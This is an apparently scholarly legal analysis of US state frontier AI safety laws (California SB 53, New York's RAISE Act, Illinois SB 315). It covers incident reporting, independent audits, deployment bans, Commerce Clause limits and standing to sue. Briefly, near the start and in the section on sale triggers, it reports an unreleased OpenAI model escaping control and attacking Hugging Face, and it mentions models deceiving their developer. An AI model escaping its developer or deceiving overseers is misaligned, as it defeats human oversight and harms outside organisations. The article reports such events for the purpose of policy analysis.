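This was close to the kind of event that SB 53's sponsors had warned about, but according to Mission Local, the state said it did not meet the act's reporting threshold. Two of the act's four categories of reportable incident require death or injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which in this act means dozens of casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The deception category fits better, but it applies only if the models deceived OpenAI itself and the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

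The legislature narrowed the definition late in the process. The California Assembly's September 2025 analysis lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also covered increased risk. A spokesman for its sponsor told the San Francisco Public Press that it could include "events that haven't yet led to harm".

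It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's internal-use summaries had warned Cal OES about such an escape. The state learned more through the Attorney General's investigation. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the Attorney General opened the investigation in September, issued the subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security.

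Several parties now want the state to receive more information. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an expert who suspects that such rules would also hold back smaller competitors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. On November 18, the state recommended broader incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

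A broader definition could make the reports harder to defend in court. Unlike reporting a death, deciding whether a near miss "increased the risk" of catastrophe requires judgment, and the Ninth Circuit has been hostile to compelled judgments even in confidential reports. A drafter could avoid the problem by listing events instead of risks. For example, the law could require developers to report whenever one of their models enters another organization's computer system without permission. That wording would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could have complied without giving an opinion on how dangerous its models were.

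## Independent audits and limits on deployment

SB 53 relies mostly on developers' reports about themselves. New York and Illinois have each tried to impose a stronger duty. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that are too dangerous, but the ban never took effect. Illinois will require developers to hire an outside auditor to check whether they keep their safety promises.

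### New York's deployment ban

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that both houses passed in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

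The bill also required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and could ask a court to block a release.

The ban was open to the same prior restraint and vagueness objections as SB 1047's. A challenger would have stressed the power to seek a court order, because an order forbidding publication is the classic prior restraint. But New York could have answered with *Corley*, in which the Second Circuit relied on what a program did to uphold an order against posting it. The vagueness objection would have been harder to answer.

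Gounardes (2025), the bill's Senate sponsor, defended it as a product safety measure in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asking, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?"

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to revise it in 2026 through what New York calls a chapter amendment. City & State New York (2025) reported that legislators at first could not accept Hochul's proposal to rewrite the bill completely, but then won some changes to the proposal. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

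In her approval message, Governor Hochul said the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). This resembles a constitutional vagueness objection, but she presented it as a concern about compliance. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

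The current text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 version and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It contains no ban on dangerous models. Most of it follows SB 53, including the ten topics of the safety framework, but it differs in several ways:

- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. SB 53 asks only how the developer "approaches" it.
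- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements.

The rulemaking power creates some constitutional risk because the office could later require developers to publish opinions that the legislature chose not to demand. A court would then have to judge that rule separately.

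The amendment removed the safeguards, the detailed test records and the ban, all of which New York could have defended as regulating conduct. As a result, the act's constitutionality, like SB 53's, depends more on compelled-speech doctrine.

### How the audit requirement reached Illinois

The RAISE Act once had an audit requirement too. The version that the New York State Senate published in March 2025 required large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. A later version kept the clause, but legislators dropped it before the June vote, so it was not in the bill that reached Hochul.

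Illinois adopted much of the same wording a year later. SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Levi and colleagues report that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers.

| | RAISE, March 2025 | RAISE, passed June 2025 | RAISE, current | Illinois SB 315 |
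|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | From 2028 |
| Large developers covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |
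| Statement on file before deployment | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The audit clauses look alike, but an auditor's work under them would have been very different because each requires the auditor to check compliance with the section of the law that contains it. In New York's March bill, that section included the deployment ban, so a private firm would have had to judge whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. The Illinois section contains no ban, and its central duty is to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework.

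### What the Illinois audit involves

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety.

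The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict copying or note-taking.

The auditor's signed report has to cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
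- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Neither has an express right to the full report, though New York's March bill would have let the attorney general read it on request.

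A developer faces a penalty for failing to get an audit, but not for an unfavorable audit alone. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the act whether or not an auditor notices.

### Arguments for and against the Illinois law

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, would have preferred a federal law and said, "The states shouldn't be doing this." According to a 2026 alert by the law firm Akerman, he argued that Congress had left states no choice and that state laws might prompt it to act.

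The Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the audits, telling legislators that Illinois lacked the necessary standards and qualified evaluators and should study the idea first. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private firms would make "highly subjective determinations". The head of the Chamber of Progress warned about exposing sensitive systems to "untested auditors".

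These were practical objections, but a lawyer could turn two of them into constitutional claims by arguing that the missing standards make the law vague and that the subjective findings are compelled opinion. Akerman expects challenges based on compelled speech, vagueness and interstate commerce, and thinks the law would probably survive all three. It argues that the required disclosures fit "comfortably" within *Zauderer* review because they describe a company's processes, not its ideology. That view was reasonable before *Sanchez* but now looks too confident. The Ninth Circuit's decision does not bind courts in Illinois, but a challenger would certainly cite it.

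### California's voluntary system

California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Neither adds an audit requirement to SB 53.

SB 813 lets independent verification organizations assess AI systems under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", so a developer can decline to take part. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

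The clearest benefit to a developer is an outside assessment to show customers, insurers or a jury. An early draft may also have included a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, a machine-generated summary. It is unclear whether any such protection survived the later amendments.

AB 1405 regulates auditors through a state registry with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version required enrolled auditors to meet minimum standards when doing audits under any state statute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law therefore affects developers mainly when another law requires an audit. For example, SB 1119, which Newsom signed the next day, requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots,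 according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

A voluntary audit raises almost no compelled-speech problem because developers can decline it, but that also lets a company avoid an audit it expects to go badly. California's voluntary approach may still make a later mandate easier to defend. If the legislature adds an audit duty to SB 53 in a few years, it could point to registered auditors and established standards, which Illinois did not have when it passed SB 315.

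### A disagreement about risk

An audit combines three legal elements: the developer admits an inspector, publishes the findings, and has a private firm judge its compliance. These elements are easiest to tell apart when the two sides disagree.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to withhold any model that would "substantially" help a novice make a biological weapon. In its tests, novices who use the model score 50% higher than those who don't. The developer decides that this increase is not substantial and releases the model. The auditor reads the same results, judges the increase substantial, and reports that the developer broke its own framework.

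#### Letting the auditor in

The disagreement does not affect the developer's duty to hand over test records. Handing them over is conduct and does not require the developer to endorse anything, so a First Amendment challenge to this part of the law would probably fail.

The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, is more relevant. It normally limits the government, not private firms. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that railroads carried out under federal rules. A developer could argue that an auditor the state requires it to hire is also searching on the state's behalf.

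A developer challenging Illinois's audit requirement would rely on *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, because an owner who refused could be arrested before anyone neutral had reviewed the demand. Illinois has a good answer, because a developer that thinks an auditor has asked for too much can refuse and pays no penalty unless the attorney general sues and persuades a court. The developer also chooses the auditor and controls how the auditor handles secrets.

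A developer might also argue that compulsory access is a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California took property from farmers by letting union organizers onto their land. But the Court said the ruling should not endanger ordinary health and safety inspections. Illinois also does not give strangers a right to enter.

In this example the auditor might want to run a new test to settle the question. The law guarantees access to "materials", but that word does not clearly cover the model itself, so a developer could insist that the auditor work only from existing records.

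#### Publishing the findings

The disagreement matters a great deal here because the developer must post a report on its own website saying that it released a model it had promised to withhold, even though the developer believes that claim is false.

It would cite *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), in which the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make a utility include a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. It would also cite *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), in which the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, struck down an Illinois law requiring an "18" label on sexually explicit video games. The court reasoned that whether a game is sexually explicit is a matter of opinion, on which sellers might disagree with the state. The same argument could be made about the word "substantially."

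The state's best comparison is with financial audits. Public companies have long had to publish an auditor's opinion of their accounts, even an unfavorable one. The auditor signs the opinion, so readers know whose it is. The Illinois report also concerns whether the company kept its own promise, whereas the newsletter in *Pacific Gas* was written by a group that often opposed the utility. The developer can publish a reply, although the act's ban on misleading statements would apply to it.

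A court could plausibly uphold the duty to publish findings of fact, such as a missed test, and strike down the duty to publish the assessment of internal controls, which is largely judgment. Illinois could reduce the risk by posting the reports itself. It already receives the redacted copies, and in *Riley* the Supreme Court treated publication by the state as the less burdensome option.

#### Letting a private firm judge compliance

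The Constitution's guarantee of due process bars a state from giving a private party unchecked power over someone else's business. The Supreme Court applied a similar limit to Congress in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), when it struck down a federal law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors.

The Illinois auditor has much less power. If the attorney general sued over the release, the auditor's report would be evidence, but a judge would decide what "substantially" meant and whether the developer had broken its promise. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a federal program in which a private company did much of the work, because the agency kept control of the decisions. A law that automatically suspended a model after a bad audit would be much harder to defend.

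The lack of auditing standards is a more serious weakness. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist for AI safety. A developer could hire a firm in good faith and later learn that the attorney general considers the firm unqualified. A court would probably not strike down the clause as vague on its face, since some firms will clearly qualify, but it might refuse to penalize a developer that made a reasonable choice.

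As under SB 53, the developer sets its own standard, so the act would not require the auditor to report tests that are too easy. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because they have few potential clients and a developer that dislikes one year's findings can hire a different firm the next. Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies are covered.

### Registration before deployment

New York and Illinois still restrict deployment in one way. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the program's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

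A challenger could call this a license to publish. Neither law lets officials reject a statement because a model is dangerous, so the comparison is weak. But under both, the statement must contain "all the information required" by the agency, which is open-ended. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that gave a mayor similarly open-ended discretion over permits for newspaper racks. A developer could argue that officials might delay a model they disliked by repeatedly asking for more information.

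Drafters could prevent this by listing everything the statement must contain and making it effective as soon as the agency receives it. They should also correct an error in both laws: the daily penalty applies to anyone who deploys a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines.

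## Tying a law's reach to activity in the state

New York's registration duty applies only to developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California's SB 53 has no comparable limit. The difference matters because a developer trains a model once, often in a single data center, and then sells access to it everywhere. It can turn off a feature for users in one state, but it cannot limit careful training to those users, so a state that regulates training affects the model that people in every other state use.

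### What the Commerce Clause still forbids

Frontier AI laws mostly avoid violating the dormant Commerce Clause's rule against favoring local businesses, because they sort developers by computing power and revenue rather than location. California's law also applies largely to Californian companies. In its complaint against Colorado, xAI (2026) lists itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as headquartered in California. New York's law applies mainly to out-of-state companies, but that alone does not make it discriminatory. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court let Maryland bar oil refiners from running gas stations, although Maryland had no refiners of its own.

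One clause of the RAISE Act is less carefully drafted. The current text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities "in New York State", so a New Jersey university doing the same research would not be exempt. The dormant Commerce Clause protects nonprofits too. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that disfavored charities serving mainly people from other states. Few universities, if any, can afford to train a frontier model, so a suit is unlikely. But the legislature could remove the risk by deleting "in New York State", which was not in the version it passed in June 2025.

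The "clearly excessive" test for even-handed laws comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), but the most important recent case for a drafter is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruelly tight confinement, wherever the farm was. The state imports most of its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers estimated that costs on the farm would rise about 9.2 percent, according to Midpage's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. They argued that a state may almost never control business beyond its borders and that the law also failed the *Pike* test, but they did not claim that California favored its own farmers.

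All nine justices rejected a nearly automatic ban on laws with effects in other states. They divided over *Pike*, and California won five to four. In the lead opinion, Justice Gorsuch stressed that producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there.

Denning (2023) declared the old bar on extraterritorial laws "dead" after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, but part of it seems to have survived. In a footnote in *Ross*, the Court distinguished an earlier case in which a state had "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State". xAI quoted that footnote in its Colorado complaint. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit relied on the same principle to rule against a Minnesota law on drug prices. The law governed what manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states if the drug eventually reached a Minnesotan.

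Drafters can also copy the structure of the law in *Ross*. California regulated what Iowa pig farmers could sell in California, and so controlled how they raised their pigs. A state that wants developers to take a precaution during training could likewise ban in-state sales of models trained without it.

### Andreessen Horowitz's argument and the reply

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that many state AI bills could still fail the *Pike* test. Its examples are a California bill on automated decisions, Colorado's SB 24-205, and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and so has a financial interest in lighter regulation.

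Critics of New York's law argue that it would require a company in Seattle or Austin to write protocols, run assessments and publish documents, and that a startup without a lawyer would suffer most. They say the local benefits are slight, because a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release something harmful. They also argue that AI developers lack the choices pork producers had in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, because nobody can keep an openly published model out of one state, a company that gives its product away has no price to raise, and a safety document cannot be limited to risks in New York.

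The argument about startups fits frontier laws poorly, because the spending and revenue thresholds for the main duties exclude nearly all startups. Perault and Ramaswamy are also inconsistent about the benefits. They write that the RAISE Act lacked "a single provision" strengthening protection against harmful AI, yet they warn that it could block the release of a dangerous open-source model. Their criticism that the act lacks protections is fairer to the current version, which dropped the release ban. Even so, the challenger must prove that the costs are clearly excessive, and large developers already publish much of what the law requires.

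Perault and Ramaswamy also overstate how close the pork producers came to winning. They write that four justices would have invalidated California's law, but according to the Federalist Society's summary, Chief Justice Roberts wanted to send the case back for a lower court to decide whether the producers had a valid *Pike* claim.

The main reply is that *Ross* lets a state set conditions on what companies sell there. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that technology has made such conditions easier to meet. In the 1990s, a federal judge struck down a New York law on online adult content partly because websites could not tell where their visitors were. Companies can now use geolocation to offer different features in different states. The essay relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the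 Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites, but the Court decided that case under the First Amendment and did not apply *Pike*.

Geolocation helps a company that runs its model on its own servers, but not one that publishes its weights, because anyone can copy them and run them in New York. This is Andreessen Horowitz's best point, and it supports the view in R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* that AI differs from pork in legally important ways. But courts seem reluctant to strike down even-handed laws on this ground. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025), which criticizes state overreach, concedes that recent decisions signal "a significant retreat" by judges. A developer of open models would probably need evidence that the law imposes serious costs on it, and the cost of publishing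 a few documents is unlikely to be enough.

### The triggers word for word

A law's trigger is the wording that determines when its duties begin and for whom.

| Law | Wording of the trigger | Express link to the state |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | A system "made publicly available to Californians for use" | Yes |
| SB 1047, as enrolled | "Before beginning to initially train a covered model" | None for developers |
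| SB 53 | "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" | None |
| RAISE Act, current | Models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state" | Yes, but a partial link is enough |

AB 2013 has the narrowest reach. A developer owes a training-data summary only if it offers its system to Californians, so it can avoid the duty by staying out of the California market. According to Sokhansanj, xAI challenged the act under the First and Fifth Amendments, not the Commerce Clause.

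The word "Californians" is a small weakness because it describes people instead of a place. Colorado's SB 24-205 had a similar problem, since it applied to developers doing business in Colorado whose systems affected a Colorado resident, wherever that resident was. xAI gave the example of a Coloradan who visits a clinic in another state that uses Grok to make a medical decision. Colorado had repealed the law by July 2026 (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), so a court may never rule on that example. But in a 2015 case on a similar point, decided before *Ross*, the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that made state residents pay artists a royalty on art they resold elsewhere. Drafters can avoid the issue by writing "users in California".

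SB 1047 was broad on its face. Its definitions of harm mentioned California only in connection with critical infrastructure, which had to matter to safety or the economy "in the state". The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. It did not limit that duty to clusters in California, so as written it would have applied to a data center in Ohio with a customer in Florida.

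SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue limit which companies it covers, but not where those companies are located. The act also does not require the third party to whom a developer deploys a model to be in California. A judge could still interpret the act as limited to conduct within the state, because California courts presume that state laws do not govern conduct elsewhere. The act's instruction that courts construe it liberally makes that interpretation slightly harder to justify.

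The RAISE Act became narrower during drafting but still reaches activity outside New York. New York State Senate's *S. 6953* (2025), the bill as introduced in March, had no geographic limit and required some companies to publish a safety protocol before training. New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B* (2025), which passed in June, removed that requirement and added the scope clause that remains today. The clause limits which models the act covers but not which conduct, so once a model operates partly in New York, its developer must also report on risks from using it internally in other states.

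### A developer in Texas

Suppose a company whose only offices and data center are in Texas earned $800 million last year. In January it starts training a model, which will take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In April its engineers begin using the model to write code. In July the company starts selling access to it online nationwide. Assume all four laws are in force, including the vetoed SB 1047.

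Under AB 2013, the company owes California nothing until July, when it must post its training-data summary.

Under SB 1047, a company that began training a model in January would first have had to secure the model, build a shutdown capability and write a safety protocol. It would also have had to assess the danger of critical harm before its engineers used the model for their own work in April. These duties would have applied before the company had any customers in California.

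SB 53 also applies from January, if a court takes the text literally. The company becomes a large frontier developer when it starts training, so it must publish a safety framework and send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Its transparency report is due in July.

The RAISE Act has no effect until July unless part of the development happens in New York. If one engineer works on the model from a Brooklyn apartment, the state could argue that the company has developed it "in part" in New York since January.

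If the company blocked all users in California and New York and had no staff in either state, AB 2013 and the RAISE Act would no longer apply, but SB 1047 and SB 53, as written, still would. The company could argue, using the footnote in *Ross*, that California was regulating a business with no connection to the state. It would probably win an as-applied challenge or persuade the court to read SB 53 more narrowly. A facial challenge would be much harder because so many of the companies SB 53 covers are based in California.

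If the company sells to Californians, California can defend the duties that apply before a sale as conditions of that sale. A condition on selling pork can likewise govern how a farmer houses pigs long before the sale. But the California Legislature did not write SB 53 as a condition of sale, so the state would have to ask the court to treat it as one.

### What a sale trigger misses

A law triggered by sale or deployment is more likely to survive a court challenge, but a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it. Thieves may steal the weights during training, or the model may escape its developer's control during a test. A law that applied only to models on sale would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack. SB 53's confidential reports, by contrast, cover internal use.

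California is better placed than other states to regulate these earlier stages because it can govern what companies do within its own borders. It could keep most of SB 53's reach by adding a clause like this:

> This chapter applies to a frontier developer that trains or uses a frontier model in California, or directs its training from California. It also applies to a developer that makes a frontier model available to users in California, beginning when it does so.

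The clause limits duties on unreleased models to activity in California, which includes training that engineers in San Francisco direct on computers elsewhere. A company that used a model only in Texas from April and released it in July would have no duties until the release. California could then require the company to describe how it had used the model since April. If the company never released the model, California would get no information about it. A California developer could also avoid the duties on unreleased models by moving the relevant staff and computers to another state.

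New York and Colorado have less to gain from such a clause because the largest developers are based elsewhere. The two states can ask a company about its past training and internal use as a condition of selling to their residents, but by then the period of risk may be over.

Congress could close this gap, because the dormant Commerce Clause limits only the states. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bill, introduced after the Hugging Face attack, that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm. A draft House bill from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If Congress passed it,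 a state law that applies once a model is deployed would be more likely to survive than one that applies from the start of training.

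## Who enforces the law and who can sue before it is enforced

A company can usually challenge a law in federal court only if someone is likely to enforce it against that company. Legislators decide who enforces the law, so they have some influence over when a company can sue and whom it can name as the defendant.

### What a drafter can choose

The enforcement provisions of a bill involve up to six choices:

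- the enforcer, usually the state attorney general but sometimes an agency, local prosecutors or private people
- the size of the penalty, and whether it depends on how serious the violation was
- whether to create a private right of action, which lets people sue a company themselves over a violation
- whether to allow a cure period, in which a company can avoid a penalty by fixing a violation after the state points it out
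- the date on which the duties begin
- whether an agency will issue rules or guidance on what the law requires

Frontier AI laws have converged on a single main enforcer and fairly small fines. California's SB 53 sets fines by severity, up to $1 million per violation, and allows only the attorney general to sue for them. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) is similar but triples the cap for later violations.

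| | SB 1047 as enrolled (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, current | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer of the main duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Harm needed for that penalty | Actual harm, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety | None | None | None |
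| Other remedies in the penalty section | Injunctions, damages, punitive damages, legal fees | None | None | None |
| Private suits over the safety duties | Not authorized | Not authorized | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out |
| Time from signing to the main duties | Never signed | 3 months | About 1 year | About 18 months |

None of the four has a cure period. Illinois legislators amended their bill to rule out private suits, the Daily Herald reported. They also gave the state's emergency management agency a small enforcement role. After notice and a hearing, the agency can impose the daily fine for a missing disclosure statement.

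SB 53 gives one group of private people, employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, the right to sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The provision creates little First Amendment risk because it regulates how a company treats its staff.

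### Standing to sue before enforcement

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning an injury that the defendant causes and that a court order can remedy. A company that has not yet broken a law must show that the threat of enforcement is already an injury.

The leading case is *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing an Ohio congressman, Steve Driehaus, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Ohio made certain false statements about candidates a crime. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission, and a commission panel found probable cause. The billboard's owner refused to display the message. Driehaus then lost the election and withdrew his complaint. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the group could still sue, because it intended to make similar accusations in later elections.

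The Court's test has three parts. Suppose a developer objects to publishing SB 53's risk summaries:

1. **The plaintiff intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects.** The developer plans to release a model without a summary and claims a right not to speak.
2. **The law arguably prohibits it.** SB 53 requires a summary with each new frontier model, so this part is easy to satisfy.
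3. **There is a credible threat of enforcement.** The developer has to show that the attorney general might realistically seek a penalty.

In *Driehaus*, the threat was credible partly because the commission handled 20 to 80 such complaints a year. A new AI law has no enforcement record, but courts do not require one. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), the Supreme Court let booksellers challenge a new law on displaying sexual material because they faced significant compliance costs and Virginia had not suggested that it would leave the law unenforced.

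A legislature cannot reliably prevent an early suit by leaving an enforcement provision out of a bill. AB 2013 has none of its own, and Sokhansanj notes that xAI sued before the attorney general had issued guidance or enforced the act against anyone. He expects enforcement to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that violate other statutes.

A duty that nobody can enforce is harder to challenge in court. In *California v. Texas* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to rule on a challenge to the federal requirement to buy health insurance because Congress had reduced the penalty to zero. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report, but its penalty section applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that wanted to challenge this requirement would probably have to show that the attorney general might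 enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

### Whom to sue: *Ex parte Young*

The Supreme Court's decision in *Ex parte Young* (1908) lets challengers sue the official who enforces a law, even though the state itself is immune under the Eleventh Amendment.

Minnesota cut railroad rates and set severe penalties for charging more. Railroad shareholders persuaded a federal judge to order the state's attorney general, Edward Young, not to enforce the new rates. Young tried to enforce them anyway, and the judge held him in contempt. The Supreme Court upheld the contempt finding. It reasoned that the state's immunity does not protect an official who enforces an unconstitutional law, so an order against the official is not an order against the state.

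This reasoning is widely regarded as a legal fiction, but nearly every suit described here depends on it. It only allows suits against officials who have "some connection with the enforcement" of the law. A developer challenging SB 53's penalties would therefore sue the attorney general. It could not sue the governor merely for signing the bill, and it would have trouble suing Cal OES, which receives the confidential reports but cannot impose the penalty.

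### The Texas abortion law

If challengers must sue an official who enforces the law, a legislature can try to prevent the suit by giving officials no role in enforcement. Texas did this in 2021 with SB 8, which banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. The law barred state officials from enforcing the ban. Instead, almost any private person, even one with no connection to the patient, could sue someone who performed or assisted a prohibited abortion and collect at least $10,000 plus legal fees.

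Abortion providers sued a state judge, a court clerk, the attorney general, several licensing officials and a private activist. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court dismissed most of the case:

- Federal courts generally cannot use *Young* to stop state judges and clerks from hearing cases, because they are not the providers' opponents.
- The attorney general had no power to enforce the ban.
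- The activist had sworn that he did not intend to sue, so he posed no credible threat.

Eight justices let the claims against the licensing officials continue, because those officials seemed able to discipline doctors who violated the ban. But the Texas Supreme Court ruled in March 2022 that they had no such power, which effectively ended the challenge. By then, SB 8 had been in force for six months, although it plainly conflicted with the U.S. Supreme Court's abortion precedents at the time.

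A legislature could write an AI safety law the same way, with a bounty for anyone who catches a developer breaking its safety framework. The *Whole Woman's Health* majority gave this design some support by observing that people often raise constitutional rights as a defense in state court rather than in their own federal suit. A defender could add that a bounty would get the law enforced when an attorney general is too busy or too friendly with the industry to act.

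The objections to this method are stronger. Chief Justice Roberts, who dissented in part, warned that a state could use it to nullify the Court's rulings. The method works equally well against any right, so a legislature that uses it for AI safety makes it easier for another state to use it against others, such as journalists. California has already imitated Texas, in a 2022 law that lets private people sue those who make or sell certain illegal guns. A federal judge blocked a related provision that could have made people who challenged state gun laws pay the government's legal fees.

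A bounty would also work poorly for frontier AI. Outsiders cannot see the confidential reports or most test records, so many suits would rest on guesses, and a developer might settle weak ones to avoid handing over its records. If the law compels opinions, a bounty would only delay the First Amendment challenge. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a private libel suit, and a developer could raise the same defense once someone sued it.

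It would have to give up official enforcement to gain even that. If New York and Illinois kept fining developers for missing disclosure statements, a challenger would still have an official to sue, at least over the disclosure duty. No AI safety law appears to have copied the Texas design.

### Private suits over companion chatbots

California's SB 1119 has a private right of action, but it differs from the Texas law in two ways. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), only a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent or guardian on the child's behalf, can sue. Certain public prosecutors can also enforce the act, so a company has officials it can sue before the act is enforced.

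The act covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. An operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new chatbot, publish a child safety policy and maintain a crisis protocol, among other duties. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. The act also brings back the perjury penalty that legislators removed from SB 1047, but applies it to the lead auditor's signature instead of the developer's.

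WilmerHale found no similar private right of action in the other AI and privacy bills it reviewed from that session, but California had already created one for chatbots. Its *SB 243*, which took effect in January 2026, lets an injured person recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

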